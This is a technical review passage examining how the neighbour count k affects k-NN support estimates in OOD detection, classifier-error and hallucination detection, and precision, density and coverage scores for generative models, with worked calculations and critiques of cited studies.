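OpenOOD is the most widely used benchmark for comparing OOD detectors on images. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), names k-NN among the methods that do well on near-OOD inputs, which come from categories similar to the familiar ones. Far-OOD inputs are more obviously different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tests many detectors on the same unfamiliar images. Some other benchmarks select images that are difficult for a particular detector, which makes their comparisons harder to interpret.

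For ImageNet, the benchmark has two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets, according to *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023). It also provides separate unfamiliar images for choosing settings such as k. Choosing k on the test images would make the detector look better than it is. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that, among detectors that work with an already trained network, k-NN performed best in OpenOOD's evaluation on both near- and far-OOD inputs. *COMBOOD*'s own method beat k-NN in most of the paper's tests.

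Newer detectors have also overtaken k-NN on ordinary ImageNet networks. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50, the network type Sun and colleagues used. The energy score had an average FPR95 of 57.48%, close to the 58.41% in the earlier study, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. ReAct lowered it to 30.77%, and SCALE, which rescales the embedding before computing the energy score, lowered it to 21.89%. The best version of Catalyst, which also uses statistics from an earlier stage of the network, reached 17.02%. The k-NN figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 54.68%, and combining contrastive training with ReAct lowered it only to 26.45%.

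The Mahalanobis distance has also become competitive again. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that embedding lengths varied far more in many networks than the method's assumptions allow. They divided each embedding by its length before calculating the distance, the same step that had proved essential for k-NN. Across 44 ImageNet networks, this consistently improved the Mahalanobis distance and made it better than the other detectors they tested, including those based on the angle between embeddings.

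Part of k-NN's original advantage may therefore have come from normalisation, which the standard Mahalanobis method does not include. But normalisation cannot explain the whole difference, because SSD+ also normalises its embeddings, and Sun and colleagues still found k-NN far better on the ImageNet network with contrastive training. Which method is better seems to depend on how closely a network's embeddings of each category follow a Gaussian distribution.

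k-NN works better with large pretrained encoders, but it is still not the best method overall. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 28.34% and an AUROC of 92.18% for k-NN with DINOv2 embeddings, on test sets with the same names as those of Sun and colleagues. FPR95 was 5.67% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but 43.25% on pictures of places. MCM, a detector that compares images with the names of the familiar categories, had an average FPR95 of 42.74%. MCM used a different encoder, CLIP, so the difference could be due to the detector, the encoder or both.

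Near-OOD inputs remain difficult for every method. Even in the original study, the contrastive CIFAR-10 network accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with an average of 11.07% on the standard test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test, for which it collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside all 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

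Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detectors, including k-NN, to eight networks trained or fine-tuned to recognise the ImageNet categories. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a version of Mahalanobis++ applied to the large encoder DINOv3. Versions of Mahalanobis++ did best on six of the eight networks, but by small margins. On ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2% of the unfamiliar pictures.

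For k-NN, the right answer for such pictures is also unclear. The 655 pictures are 1.3% of the validation set. If the training set contains a similar share, about 17,000 of its pictures also show something outside the 1,000 categories. The barb may then have a few other barbs among its neighbours, all with the wrong label. With a small k, its radius would be short, correctly indicating that the training data contain similar pictures, but the benchmark would count "familiar" as an error.

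## Does estimated support predict how a model behaves, and does k change the finding?

A model can still get a familiar input wrong, as the example of the mislabelled barb suggests. Researchers have therefore compared support with model behaviour, and found that it is related to how easily a classifier's prediction flips, how an image generator arrives at an image, and which inputs a classifier gets wrong. But in studies that also measured how close an input was to the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one category to another, closeness to the boundary was a more useful signal than support. Changing k usually made little difference to the average results, although the studies rarely checked whether the same points still counted as poorly supported.

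### How easily a prediction flips

Gemou and colleagues took embeddings from eight pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 for images, BERT for text and CLIP for both. They froze the encoders, so the embeddings never changed, and trained only a linear classifier, or head, on top. The five datasets were simple drawn shapes, handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays, film reviews (IMDb), and film posters paired with plot summaries (MM-IMDb).

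For each embedding, they took the runner-up category as the target and measured two things. Local support was the distance to the 20th-nearest training example of the target category. The distance to the decision boundary was

$$d_{\mathrm{bd}}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|}$$

where g is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores and the denominator is how fast that gap changes as the embedding moves. With a linear head, the gap changes at a constant rate, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary between the two categories.

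A search program then moved the embedding in small steps in the direction that raises the target's score, staying within a fixed distance of the start. It stopped when the prediction flipped or it ran out of steps. The success rate is the share of embeddings whose prediction flipped.

Models with similar accuracy had very different success rates. On MNIST, two encoders differed by one percentage point in accuracy and by 65 points in success rate. Retraining only the head could also change the success rate considerably. With BERT embeddings of film reviews, the success rate varied by 33 points across the retrained heads, although their accuracy was the same to two decimal places. Support cannot explain this variation, because the embeddings and training examples were the same each time and only the boundary changed.

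A flip can also end in a region with few examples of the target category. Gemou and colleagues call this an unsupported flip, and they call a flip supported if it ends close enough to target examples. Models with a high success rate generally also had a high rate of supported flips. Chest X-rays had more failed searches and fewer supported flips than the other datasets, perhaps because pneumonia and normal X-rays differ only subtly.

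Gemou and colleagues then fitted models to predict whether a search would succeed and how far the embedding would move, and tested them on held-out examples. Accuracy and training loss explained little of the variation, while distance to the boundary explained much more. Adding the k-NN radius improved the predictions further on each dataset. They conclude that boundary distance and support together govern how predictions flip.

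That conclusion is too strong for support, because the search never looks at the training data. With a linear head, the direction that raises the target's score is the same everywhere, so the search moves in a straight line. If there are only two categories, the prediction flips once the search has travelled

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\cos\theta}$$

where θ is the angle between the search direction and the shortest route to the boundary. This angle is the same for every embedding with the same head. For a given head and starting category, the distance to the boundary therefore decides the outcome, and the radius has nothing to add.

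The improvement must come from elsewhere. The radius may help distinguish between heads, encoders or categories, or it may compensate for a fitted model that cannot represent a sharp cut-off. Either would make the radius useful for prediction without showing that strong support makes a prediction easier to flip.

In a small case study, Gemou and colleagues made the search use the training data by penalising the distance to the nearest target examples. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed to reach a 3 and ended 11.32 from the nearest training 3. The modified search succeeded and ended 6.06 away. However, it also adjusted its step size and its maximum distance to the data, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

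### What their sweep over k covered

Gemou and colleagues repeated the analysis with k = 5, 10, 20 and 50. They measured the Spearman correlation between the radius and success, and how well boundary distance and support together predicted success. Both varied only mildly with k and were strongest at k = 20, the value used in the main experiments, so the main results are slightly better than the other three values would have given.

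They also rescaled the radii, by the overall variance of the embeddings or by the median distance between pairs of points, and the results changed by less than 0.02. This offers little reassurance, because dividing every radius by the same number cannot change a Spearman correlation. The check is informative only when it combines encoders whose distances have different scales, or rescales each coordinate separately.

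The sweep did not cover the division into supported and unsupported flips. That division requires a radius cut-off, so it is probably more sensitive to k than a correlation is.

A sweep over k also cannot address the weaknesses of the radius that Gemou and colleagues list, such as its sensitivity to unequal categories. Suppose two categories are equally concentrated, but one has a tenth as many training examples. If the data vary in 20 directions, the smaller category's radii will be about 12% longer at both k = 5 and k = 50. The results would look stable across k because the bias is the same at each value.

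The flips are also limited as evidence because the experiments used only linear heads and because a change to an embedding may not correspond to any realistic change to the X-ray or review itself.

### Path energy in image generators

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching*, studied support in a different kind of model. A flow-matching model generates an image by starting from random noise and moving it step by step along a learned velocity field. They define the energy of the path as

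$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \|v(x(t),t)\|^2 \, dt$$

where v is the velocity at point x(t) and time t. A program can add this up while it generates the image, at almost no extra cost.

Images with high-energy paths tended to show their category more clearly, as measured with CLIP. They also tended to lie in regions with fewer training images. To measure this, Li, Hu and colleagues described each image by 22 numbers for its colours, textures and edges, reduced these to two coordinates, and estimated support with k = 50. For 2,000 images from a CIFAR-10 model, the Spearman correlation between energy and support was −0.54 with 10 generation steps and −0.65 with 150. For an ImageNet model, it was about −0.4.

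An appendix tests other values of k on CIFAR-10:

| k | Correlation, 150 steps | Difference from k = 50 | Correlation, 10 steps | Difference from k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.57 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.59 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −0.63 | 0.02 | −0.60 | 0.06 |
| 50 | −0.65 | – | −0.54 | – |
| 100 | −0.63 | 0.02 | −0.56 | 0.02 |

Li, Hu and colleagues write that the correlation varies by at most 0.05 around its value at k = 50, but three of the eight differences in their table are larger. With 10 steps, the correlation ranges from −0.44 to −0.60. The correlation is negative at every k they tried, but its strength depends on k more than they say.

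Sampling noise probably explains most of the drop at k = 5 with 150 steps. By the earlier $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule, this noise is about three times as large at k = 5 as at k = 50. If support varies across the images about as much as it does in a two-dimensional bell curve, the extra noise would weaken a correlation of −0.65 to about −0.59. Noise cannot explain the results with 10 steps, where k = 10 and k = 20 give a stronger correlation than k = 50.

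The choice of features mattered much more than k. On ImageNet, with k fixed at 50, the correlation was −0.38 with the two coordinates and −0.67 with all 22 measurements. With features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, it was −0.72 for 10 coordinates and −0.74 for 22. The sweep over k appears to use the two coordinates, because its k = 50 row matches the main results, so it does not show how k would affect the stronger correlations.

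Li, Hu and colleagues recalculated the energy for 200 paths of a face-generating model, using two numerical solvers and 50, 100 or 200 steps. Every pair of the resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.992. The choice of solver and the number of steps, at least in that range, hardly affect which images have high energy.

### What the theory says about energy and support

Li, Hu and colleagues also prove that, for straight-line paths from noise to data, the squared speed at a point lies between 0.5 and 12 times the negative logarithm of the density there, up to an additive constant. Low density therefore tends to go with high speed. But the two multipliers differ by a factor of 24, so the bounds do not guarantee that the less supported of two images has the higher energy.

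The density in the theorem also differs from the one in the experiments. It refers to partly generated images, and the theorem assumes that a single training image accounts for most of the density at a given point. In effect, the theorem is about the distance to one training image, whereas the experiments measure support from 50. The theorem also concerns the velocity field that fits the training set perfectly, which a trained network only approximates.

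That perfect field shows why it would be valuable to extend the sweep, which starts at k = 5, to k = 1, where copied images would stand out most. On celebrity faces, 98% of the images it generated were near-copies of training pictures, and its peak energy was higher than that of trained networks. A near-copy of an isolated training picture is very close to its nearest neighbour but far from its 50th, so it would seem extremely well supported with k = 1 and poorly supported with k = 50.

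### Finding a classifier's mistakes

The idea of using nearby training examples to judge a single prediction is older than the current work on support. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other category}}{\text{distance to the predicted category}}$$

A low score means the input is closer to some other category than to the predicted one. Before measuring these distances, the method can remove the training examples with the longest k-NN radii from each category, so a few outliers do not make a category seem close.

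Jiang and colleagues used k = 10 and observed that the exact value mattered little. This is unsurprising, because k only determines which training examples to remove. They skipped the removal step for their four larger image datasets, so those results don't depend on k.

The trust score identified errors better than the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets with few dimensions. With image networks it offered little or no improvement, even after Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 20 coordinates, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Under the assumptions of their theory, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The prediction may still be wrong in regions where even the best classifier often errs.

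*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), a later method, combines the neighbours with the classifier's output. In a test on credit-card defaults, it generally lowered the confidence of wrong predictions, most of all where the data were dense. High density alone should not increase trust, because many nearby examples can be strong evidence against a prediction if they belong to a different category.

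Li, Chen and colleagues, whose combined score handled the two crescents earlier, use both kinds of information. Their ambiguity score compares the predicted category with its strongest competitor, and their atypicality score measures how sparse the predicted category is around the input. If all categories are the same size, the ambiguity score ranks inputs by

$$\frac{r_{\text{predicted}}}{r_{\text{competitor}}}$$

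where each r is the k-NN radius within that category. With k = 1, this is the inverse of the trust score without the removal step. The method therefore adds a measure of absolute support to what is largely the 2018 idea with a larger k.

Most of the signal came from ambiguity rather than absolute support. Li, Chen and colleagues gave atypicality a weight of 0.2 in most experiments and only 0.01 on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Performance was typically best at such intermediate weights, so support still added something.

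The performance score measures how early the misclassified inputs appear in the ranking. A random order scores about 50%. On CIFAR-10, where the network misclassified 19.7% of the test pictures, a perfect order would score about 90%. The combined method scored 78.8%, and the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, a simple measure of its uncertainty, scored 77.8%. On AG News, a collection of news articles embedded with BERT, the combined method scored 86.3% and entropy scored 85.1%.

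The advantage was larger when half the test inputs were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network. For pictures of house numbers, the combined method then scored 65.8%, while entropy did no better than chance. Both parts of the method use distances to training examples, so this improvement over the classifier's own output is not due to absolute support alone.

### A wide sweep with a small effect

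Li, Chen and colleagues set k in each category to

$$k_c = \frac{\alpha \, n_c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $n_c$ is the category's size and N is the size of the whole training set. They used α = 0.3 and tested values from 0.1 to 3. Performance varied by less than 2%. The table shows the approximate k that the formula gives if all categories are equally large:

| Dataset | Training examples | Categories | k at α = 0.3 | k from α = 0.1 to α = 3 |
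|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 7 | 2 to 67 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 to 11 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 4 | 26 | 9 to 260 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 560,000 | 14 | 16 | 5 to 160 |

This is good evidence that the overall ranking of likely mistakes does not depend on a finely tuned k, but weaker evidence about absolute support, because the weights make ambiguity dominate the result. On ImageNet-100, the atypicality score has a weight of only 0.01, so large changes in it could have almost no effect on performance. Varying k with the atypicality score alone would be more informative.

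### When unfamiliar inputs are easy

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tested whether an OOD detector could replace a measurement of accuracy. The study trained classifiers to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images, with heavy random noise added during training. It then flagged test images whose k-NN radius was longer than that of 99% of the noisy reference images.

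The results differed between two sets of test images:

- **Simulated images without the added noise:** The detector flagged between 48% and 92% of them at k = 1, depending on the classifier. Accuracy nevertheless remained high.
- **Real radar images of the same targets:** The detector flagged only 16% to 32% of them at k = 1, but accuracy was lower.

A likely explanation is that removing the noise makes an image different from the training data without making it harder to classify. The radius measures this difference, which the classifier may have learned to ignore.

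The same caution applies when comparing classifiers. On real images taken from a much steeper angle, the most accurate of the four classifiers was also the one with which the detector flagged the most images (95.6%). The steep-angle set has only 114 images, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

### Language models

For language models, the best evidence on k-NN support comes from fairly small encoders such as BERT, which both Gemou and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues used for text classification. Support is harder to measure for a large chatbot. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that the training data are often secret and that, even if public, they would take too much computation to process in full. A small sample can misrepresent such varied data.

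Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to detect a small Llama model's wrong answers to 1,319 multiple-choice questions. One of their scores requires the average embedding of the training data. When they estimated that average from the training questions of the same test, the score's AUROC was 62.8%, slightly below the 63.2% of perplexity, a standard measure of how unsure the model is about its words. When they instead calculated a substitute from the model's weights, the AUROC rose to 66.1%.

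A score based on distance to the boundaries between possible next words did better still, at 68% to 69%. This fits the finding that boundary distance is more informative than support for classifiers, although Liu and colleagues did not test a k-NN estimate.

Many other methods also use a reference set without counting neighbours. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) measures distance to training data with variants of the Mahalanobis distance. These variants have no k, so they cannot show how a k-NN estimate depends on k.

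*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses k-NN distances between a model's internal activations as a baseline for finding biased human feedback. It tried seven values of k from 1 to 100 and kept the one with the best AUROC, which was 5 for detecting a preference for long answers and 10 for detecting a preference for flattering ones. The two values are close, but picking the best of seven can make small random differences look meaningful.

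*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses density differently, generating several answers to the same question and measuring how densely they cluster. Correct answers tended to lie in denser regions when fewer than half the answers were wrong, but in sparser regions when more than three quarters were wrong. Density can therefore mislead when used this way, because it followed the majority of answers whether or not they were right.

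### Why results at different k tend to agree

Estimates at different k are not independent checks, because the 50 nearest neighbours always include the 20 nearest. If the density is the same everywhere, all differences between points are due to chance, yet the radii at $k_1$ and a larger $k_2$ still have a correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k_1}{k_2}}$$

This correlation is 0.63 for k = 20 and k = 50, and 0.71 for k = 10 and k = 20, so two rankings can agree fairly well even when neither contains any information about density.

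A range of k that looks wide may also change the neighbourhood very little. If the data vary in 20 directions, a tenfold increase in k increases the neighbourhood's radius by only about 12%, as calculated earlier. A sweep from k = 5 to k = 50 then mostly tests the effect of noise and provides little evidence about whether a much larger neighbourhood would give the same result.

Testing more values of k is feasible. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) tried 13 values from 1 to 500 on images of digits and clothing, and its uncertainty estimates improved steadily as k grew. This result does not apply to k-NN density, because the method uses neighbours to approximate a calculation over all stored activations, so a larger k brings it closer to the full calculation. In a density estimate, a larger k also makes the estimate less local.

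### A stable average can hide changed verdicts

Most sweeps report how strongly support correlates with some behaviour at each k. That correlation can stay the same even when the ranking of points by support changes. Suppose support has a Spearman correlation of −0.6 with energy at both k = 5 and k = 50. The correlation between the two support rankings could then be anything from −0.28 to 1. The lowest values are unrealistic because the two estimates share neighbours, but the stable −0.6 does not by itself show that the rankings agree.

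Even closely matching rankings can give different verdicts. Suppose a detector flags the 5% of points with the longest radii at each k, and the logarithms of the radii follow a joint bell curve:

| Spearman correlation between the two sets of radii | Share of flagged points that are flagged at both k |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 89% |

At a correlation of 0.95, which most researchers would consider excellent, a quarter of the flagged points would no longer be flagged if the user chose the other k.

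The radar study provides some real figures. These are the shares of the 1,345 real images from ordinary angles that the detector flagged with each classifier:

| Classifier | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.2% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| B | 30.3% | 28.3% | 18.2% |
| C | 15.8% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| D | 32.1% | 32.9% | 26.1% |

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* treats the variation across k as insignificant and attributes it to the lower noise at large k. That is reasonable for the study's main conclusion about accuracy. But with classifier B, at least 160 images change from outliers at k = 1 to familiar at k = 100. With classifier D, the shares at k = 1 and k = 10 are almost equal, but the detector may have flagged different images at each k.

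A stronger check is to compare the flagged points directly. For each k, we set the threshold so that the detector flags the same share of familiar inputs, and then calculate

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{points flagged at both } k}{\text{points flagged at either } k}$$

If a detector flags 500 of 10,000 points at each of two values of k, and 375 of them are the same, the overlap is 375/625, or 60% of all the points flagged. Two random selections of 500 would overlap by about 3%.

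To interpret the 60% overlap, we also need to know how much the flagged points change when k stays the same but the reference sample changes. We can measure this by splitting the reference set randomly into two halves and comparing the points flagged with each half. If the overlap is again about 60%, changing k matters no more than drawing a different sample. Using one half for k = 20 and the other for k = 50 also removes the agreement that comes from shared neighbours.

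Accuracy is worth measuring separately on points that are flagged at one k but not another. If the classifier is as accurate on points flagged only at k = 5 as on points that are never flagged, the extra flags do not help to find its mistakes. If it is clearly less accurate on them, using the smaller k reveals a weakness that would be missed with the larger k, even if the average correlation is the same for both.

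## How does k move the scores given to generative models?

A generative model produces new images, sounds or texts meant to resemble its training data. Researchers also score these models with k-NN radii, but they centre the balls on real samples instead of on the input they want to judge. Each ball reaches its sample's k-th nearest real neighbour, and together the balls approximate the region that the real data occupy. A generated sample counts as realistic if it falls inside at least one ball. A larger k enlarges every ball, so it tends to raise the scores of good and bad generators alike.

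### Four scores from the same kind of ball

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced this construction to compute two scores, precision and recall. Precision measures realism as the share of generated samples that lie in at least one real sample's ball. Recall measures variety as the share of real samples that lie in at least one generated sample's ball. In the paper, a face generator restricted to its single most typical output had high precision and zero recall.

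"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" uses k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. Larger values of k raised both precision and recall until they levelled off near 1, which k = 3 avoided most of the time. This is a reason to use k = 3 for scoring models, but it doesn't show that the nearest-neighbour balls match the true region at that value. The scores shifted fairly consistently with k, which suggests that k affects the scores more than the ranking of the models, at least for versions of a single generator.

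Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density as a replacement for precision and coverage as a replacement for recall. For n real samples and M generated samples, with $B_i$ as the ball around real sample i and $y_j$ as generated sample j, the definitions are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[y_j \text{ lies in at least one } B_i\right]$$

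$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(\text{number of balls } B_i \text{ that contain } y_j\right)$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[B_i \text{ contains at least one } y_j\right]$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Naeem and colleagues used k = 5 with 10,000 samples of each kind. Unlike the other scores, density can exceed 1.

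A generated sample's k-occurrence among the real data, the count used earlier to identify hubs, is the number of balls around real samples that contain it. Density is therefore the average k-occurrence of the generated samples divided by k, and precision is the share of generated samples that are not antihubs.

### What a perfect generator would score

If the generated samples come from the same distribution as the real ones, the expected density is 1 for every k, because the average k-occurrence is k. Precision has no such formula because it depends on the share of antihubs, which varies with the data, the sample size and k.

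Naeem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67 for two sets of points drawn from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. With VGG16 embeddings, 20–31% of real pictures were antihubs at k = 5, as reported earlier, so even a fresh set of real pictures would have a precision of only about 0.7 to 0.8. A generator with a precision of 0.75 might be nearly perfect or clearly flawed, depending on the embedding.

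Coverage does have a formula. Take one real sample and sort all the other samples, real and generated, by their distance from it. The sample is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in this combined list are all real. If both kinds come from the same distribution, every order of real and generated samples is equally likely, so the expected coverage is

$$1 - \frac{(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-k)}{(M+n-1)(M+n-2)\cdots(M+n-k)}$$

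If n and M are equal and large, each neighbour has a probability of about one half of being real. The chance that all k are real is then about $2^{-k}$, so the expected coverage is about $1 - 2^{-k}$. This value does not depend on the type of data or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 because it is the smallest value that gives a perfect generator an expected coverage above 0.95.

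The same argument gives the expected coverage of an imperfect generator if part of its output is noise that lies outside every ball, because the noise only reduces M. The table shows the results for large samples. All columns except the last assume equal numbers of real and generated samples.

| k | Perfect generator | Half noise | Nine-tenths noise | Perfect, but a fifth as many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
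| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.704 | 0.249 | 0.421 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.379 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.614 | 0.838 |

With k = 3, a perfect generator has a coverage of 0.875. A generator whose output is half noise has almost the same coverage, 0.868, with k = 5. With k = 10, the half-noise generator scores higher than a perfect one does with k = 5. Coverage values from papers that use different k are therefore not comparable, and neither are values from papers with different ratios of generated to real samples.

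Even when each score is divided by the perfect generator's score, the half-noise generator's score rises from 0.80 with k = 3 to 0.90 with k = 5 and 0.98 with k = 10. A large k brings the best possible score close to 1 but makes the score less sensitive to bad output, because one generated sample is enough to cover a ball.

### One outlier can make a large region look supported

An outlier among the real samples is far from its neighbours, so its ball is very large. In one test, Naeem and colleagues drew real and generated samples from 64-dimensional normal distributions. They added one real outlier, at 3 in every coordinate, and moved the generated distribution away from the real one. Precision should have fallen steadily, but it began to rise again once the shift exceeded 0.5 per coordinate.

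The rise comes from the large ball around the outlier. The outlier is 24 from the centre of the real data, and with 10,000 real samples its fifth-nearest neighbour is about 22 away, which sets the ball's radius. Generated samples shifted by 1 in every coordinate hardly overlap with the real data, but they are only about 18 from the outlier, so nearly all of them fall inside its ball and count as realistic.

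Recall has the same weakness with generated outliers. When Naeem and colleagues added one outlying image for every ten ordinary ones, recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms. Coverage rose by less than 2%, because it doesn't use balls around generated samples.

Density limits the effect of an outlier by counting how many balls contain each generated sample. A sample inside only the outlier's ball adds 1/k to the sum instead of 1, so at k = 5 a single outlier can raise density by at most 0.2. But if five outliers lie close together and k = 5, each has only four neighbours in the group, so all five balls extend to the main data. A generated sample in the gap could then lie in all five balls and add the full 1.

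Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, found a severe case of this in images that the model ResFlow generated to imitate CIFAR-10. The density was 2.47, even though 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained no generated images. Four balls contained more than 10,000 generated images each. These were centred on unusual pictures, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seems to have two legs.

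At k = 5, four balls can add at most 0.8 to the score, so the four pictures that Salvy and colleagues blame for the high score account for no more than a third of it. The rest came from other balls, 430 of which held between 101 and 10,000 generated images each.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues changed density in three ways. They shorten any radius above the median radius to the median, so that outliers no longer have huge balls. They also limit each generated sample's contribution to 1:

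$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min\left(\frac{\text{number of shortened balls that contain } y_j}{k},\; 1\right)$$

Finally, they divide the result by the score that the real samples get when measured against each other, and cap the outcome at 1.

Limiting each sample's contribution prevents samples that lie in many balls from making up for bad ones. In the paper's example with k = 2, two generated samples each lie in three balls and a third lies in none. The ordinary density is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1, a perfect score despite the bad sample. When each contribution is limited to 1, the density is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

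Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a similar remedy in 2019 when they scored individual images, discarding the half of the balls with the largest radii. They did not apply it to precision because they expected few generated samples to land in the sparse regions where balls are large. The ResFlow images show that this expectation can be badly wrong.

Shortening the radii changed the order of the models completely. These are the results for six of the 13 CIFAR-10 generators, all with k = 5:

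| Generator | Density | Density with shortened radii | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ACGAN-Mod | 2.28 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LSGM-ODE | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| PFGM++ | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| BigGAN | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The five generators with the highest density were the five with the lowest Clipped Density. Clipped Density agrees better with human judgements. On three of four datasets, including CIFAR-10, it had a correlation above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. On the fourth, the face dataset FFHQ, the correlation was not significant.

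However, the shorter radii also penalise realistic but unusual images. On ImageNet, the scores before and after the division imply that real images score only about 0.39 when measured against each other. A generator can score higher than this by avoiding rare kinds of image. One scored about 1.6 times as high, and the cap reduced this ratio to the maximum of 1.00.

Clipped Coverage keeps the full radii but counts the generated samples in each real ball, up to a maximum of k:

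$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(\frac{\text{number of generated samples in } B_i}{k},\; 1\right)$$

At this stage the score still depends on k. From the formula that Salvy and colleagues derive, a perfect generator with large, equal samples would get

$$1 - \frac{1}{4^k}\binom{2k}{k}$$

which is 0.69 for k = 3, 0.75 for k = 5 and 0.82 for k = 10. To remove this dependence, they calculate the expected score for every possible number of good samples, from none to all M. They then find the number whose expected score matches the observed one, and report it as a share of M. A Clipped Coverage of 0.6 therefore means that the generator covers the real data as well as a mixture of 60% real samples and 40% noise would.

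### How well the clipped scores hold up

Salvy and colleagues tested this calibration by replacing a growing share of a set of real CIFAR-10 pictures with noise. Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score that fell in proportion to the noise. Clipped Density and most other realism scores also fell in proportion, because they are averages over the generated samples. Both clipped scores did the same on ImageNet with 50,000 pictures per set.

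The test confirms the calculation for a mixture of perfect images and pure noise, which actual generators rarely produce. If every image is slightly wrong, a small ball may exclude most of them and a larger ball may include them, so the score can still depend on k. Salvy and colleagues interpret the best scores on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, about 0.4, as equivalent to 40% good samples, but that equivalence may hold only for the k they used.

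One sweep over k used DINOv2 embeddings of 50,000 real faces from FFHQ and 50,000 faces from a diffusion model. The scores rose with k, but the two clipped scores remained relatively stable. The sweep covers only one generator, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of several generators would stay the same as k changes. It also uses the one dataset where the clipped scores did not track human judgement. The choice of score matters too. At k = 5, the same faces had a precision of 0.74, a density of 0.65 and a Clipped Density of 0.41.

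To test stability across sample sizes, Salvy and colleagues mixed 80% real ImageNet pictures with 20% noise, so the correct score was 0.8 at every sample size. The standard deviation of both scores fell in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and was below 0.01 with 50,000 samples. But the test could not detect a systematic drift in the score of an actual generator, because the correct score was fixed by design.

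### Should k grow with the sample?

A fixed k of 3 or 5 conflicts with the theory of density estimation, in which k has to grow with the sample size. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting k in proportion to the square root of the sample size. It treats the comparison as a classification problem, in which a classifier counts the real and generated points among a point's k nearest neighbours and uses those counts to guess whether the point itself is real or generated. The more errors even a good classifier makes, the more similar the real and generated distributions are.

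Sykes and colleagues vary how heavily a classifier's errors on real samples count, which gives a curve of precision and recall values. The usual precision is the value at the end of the curve where the classifier is not allowed to mistake any real sample for a generated one. They prove that their estimate approaches the true curve on average if k grows without limit, k/n shrinks to zero, and the samples used to measure errors are separate from those used as neighbours.

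One experiment compared k = 4 and k = 100 on pairs of Gaussian distributions in 64 dimensions, with 10,000 samples from each distribution. Whether the two sets of samples were kept separate strongly affected the estimated curves at k = 4 but made little difference at k = 100.

This advice doesn't apply to ordinary coverage. With k = 100, a generator whose output is 90% noise would have an expected coverage of 0.9999. The classifier can use a large k because it compares the numbers of real and generated neighbours, whereas coverage depends only on whether the ball contains any generated sample. A large k doesn't protect precision from outliers either. On Gaussian mixtures with k = 100, the curve based on the balls of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues was too high because samples in sparse regions had very large balls.

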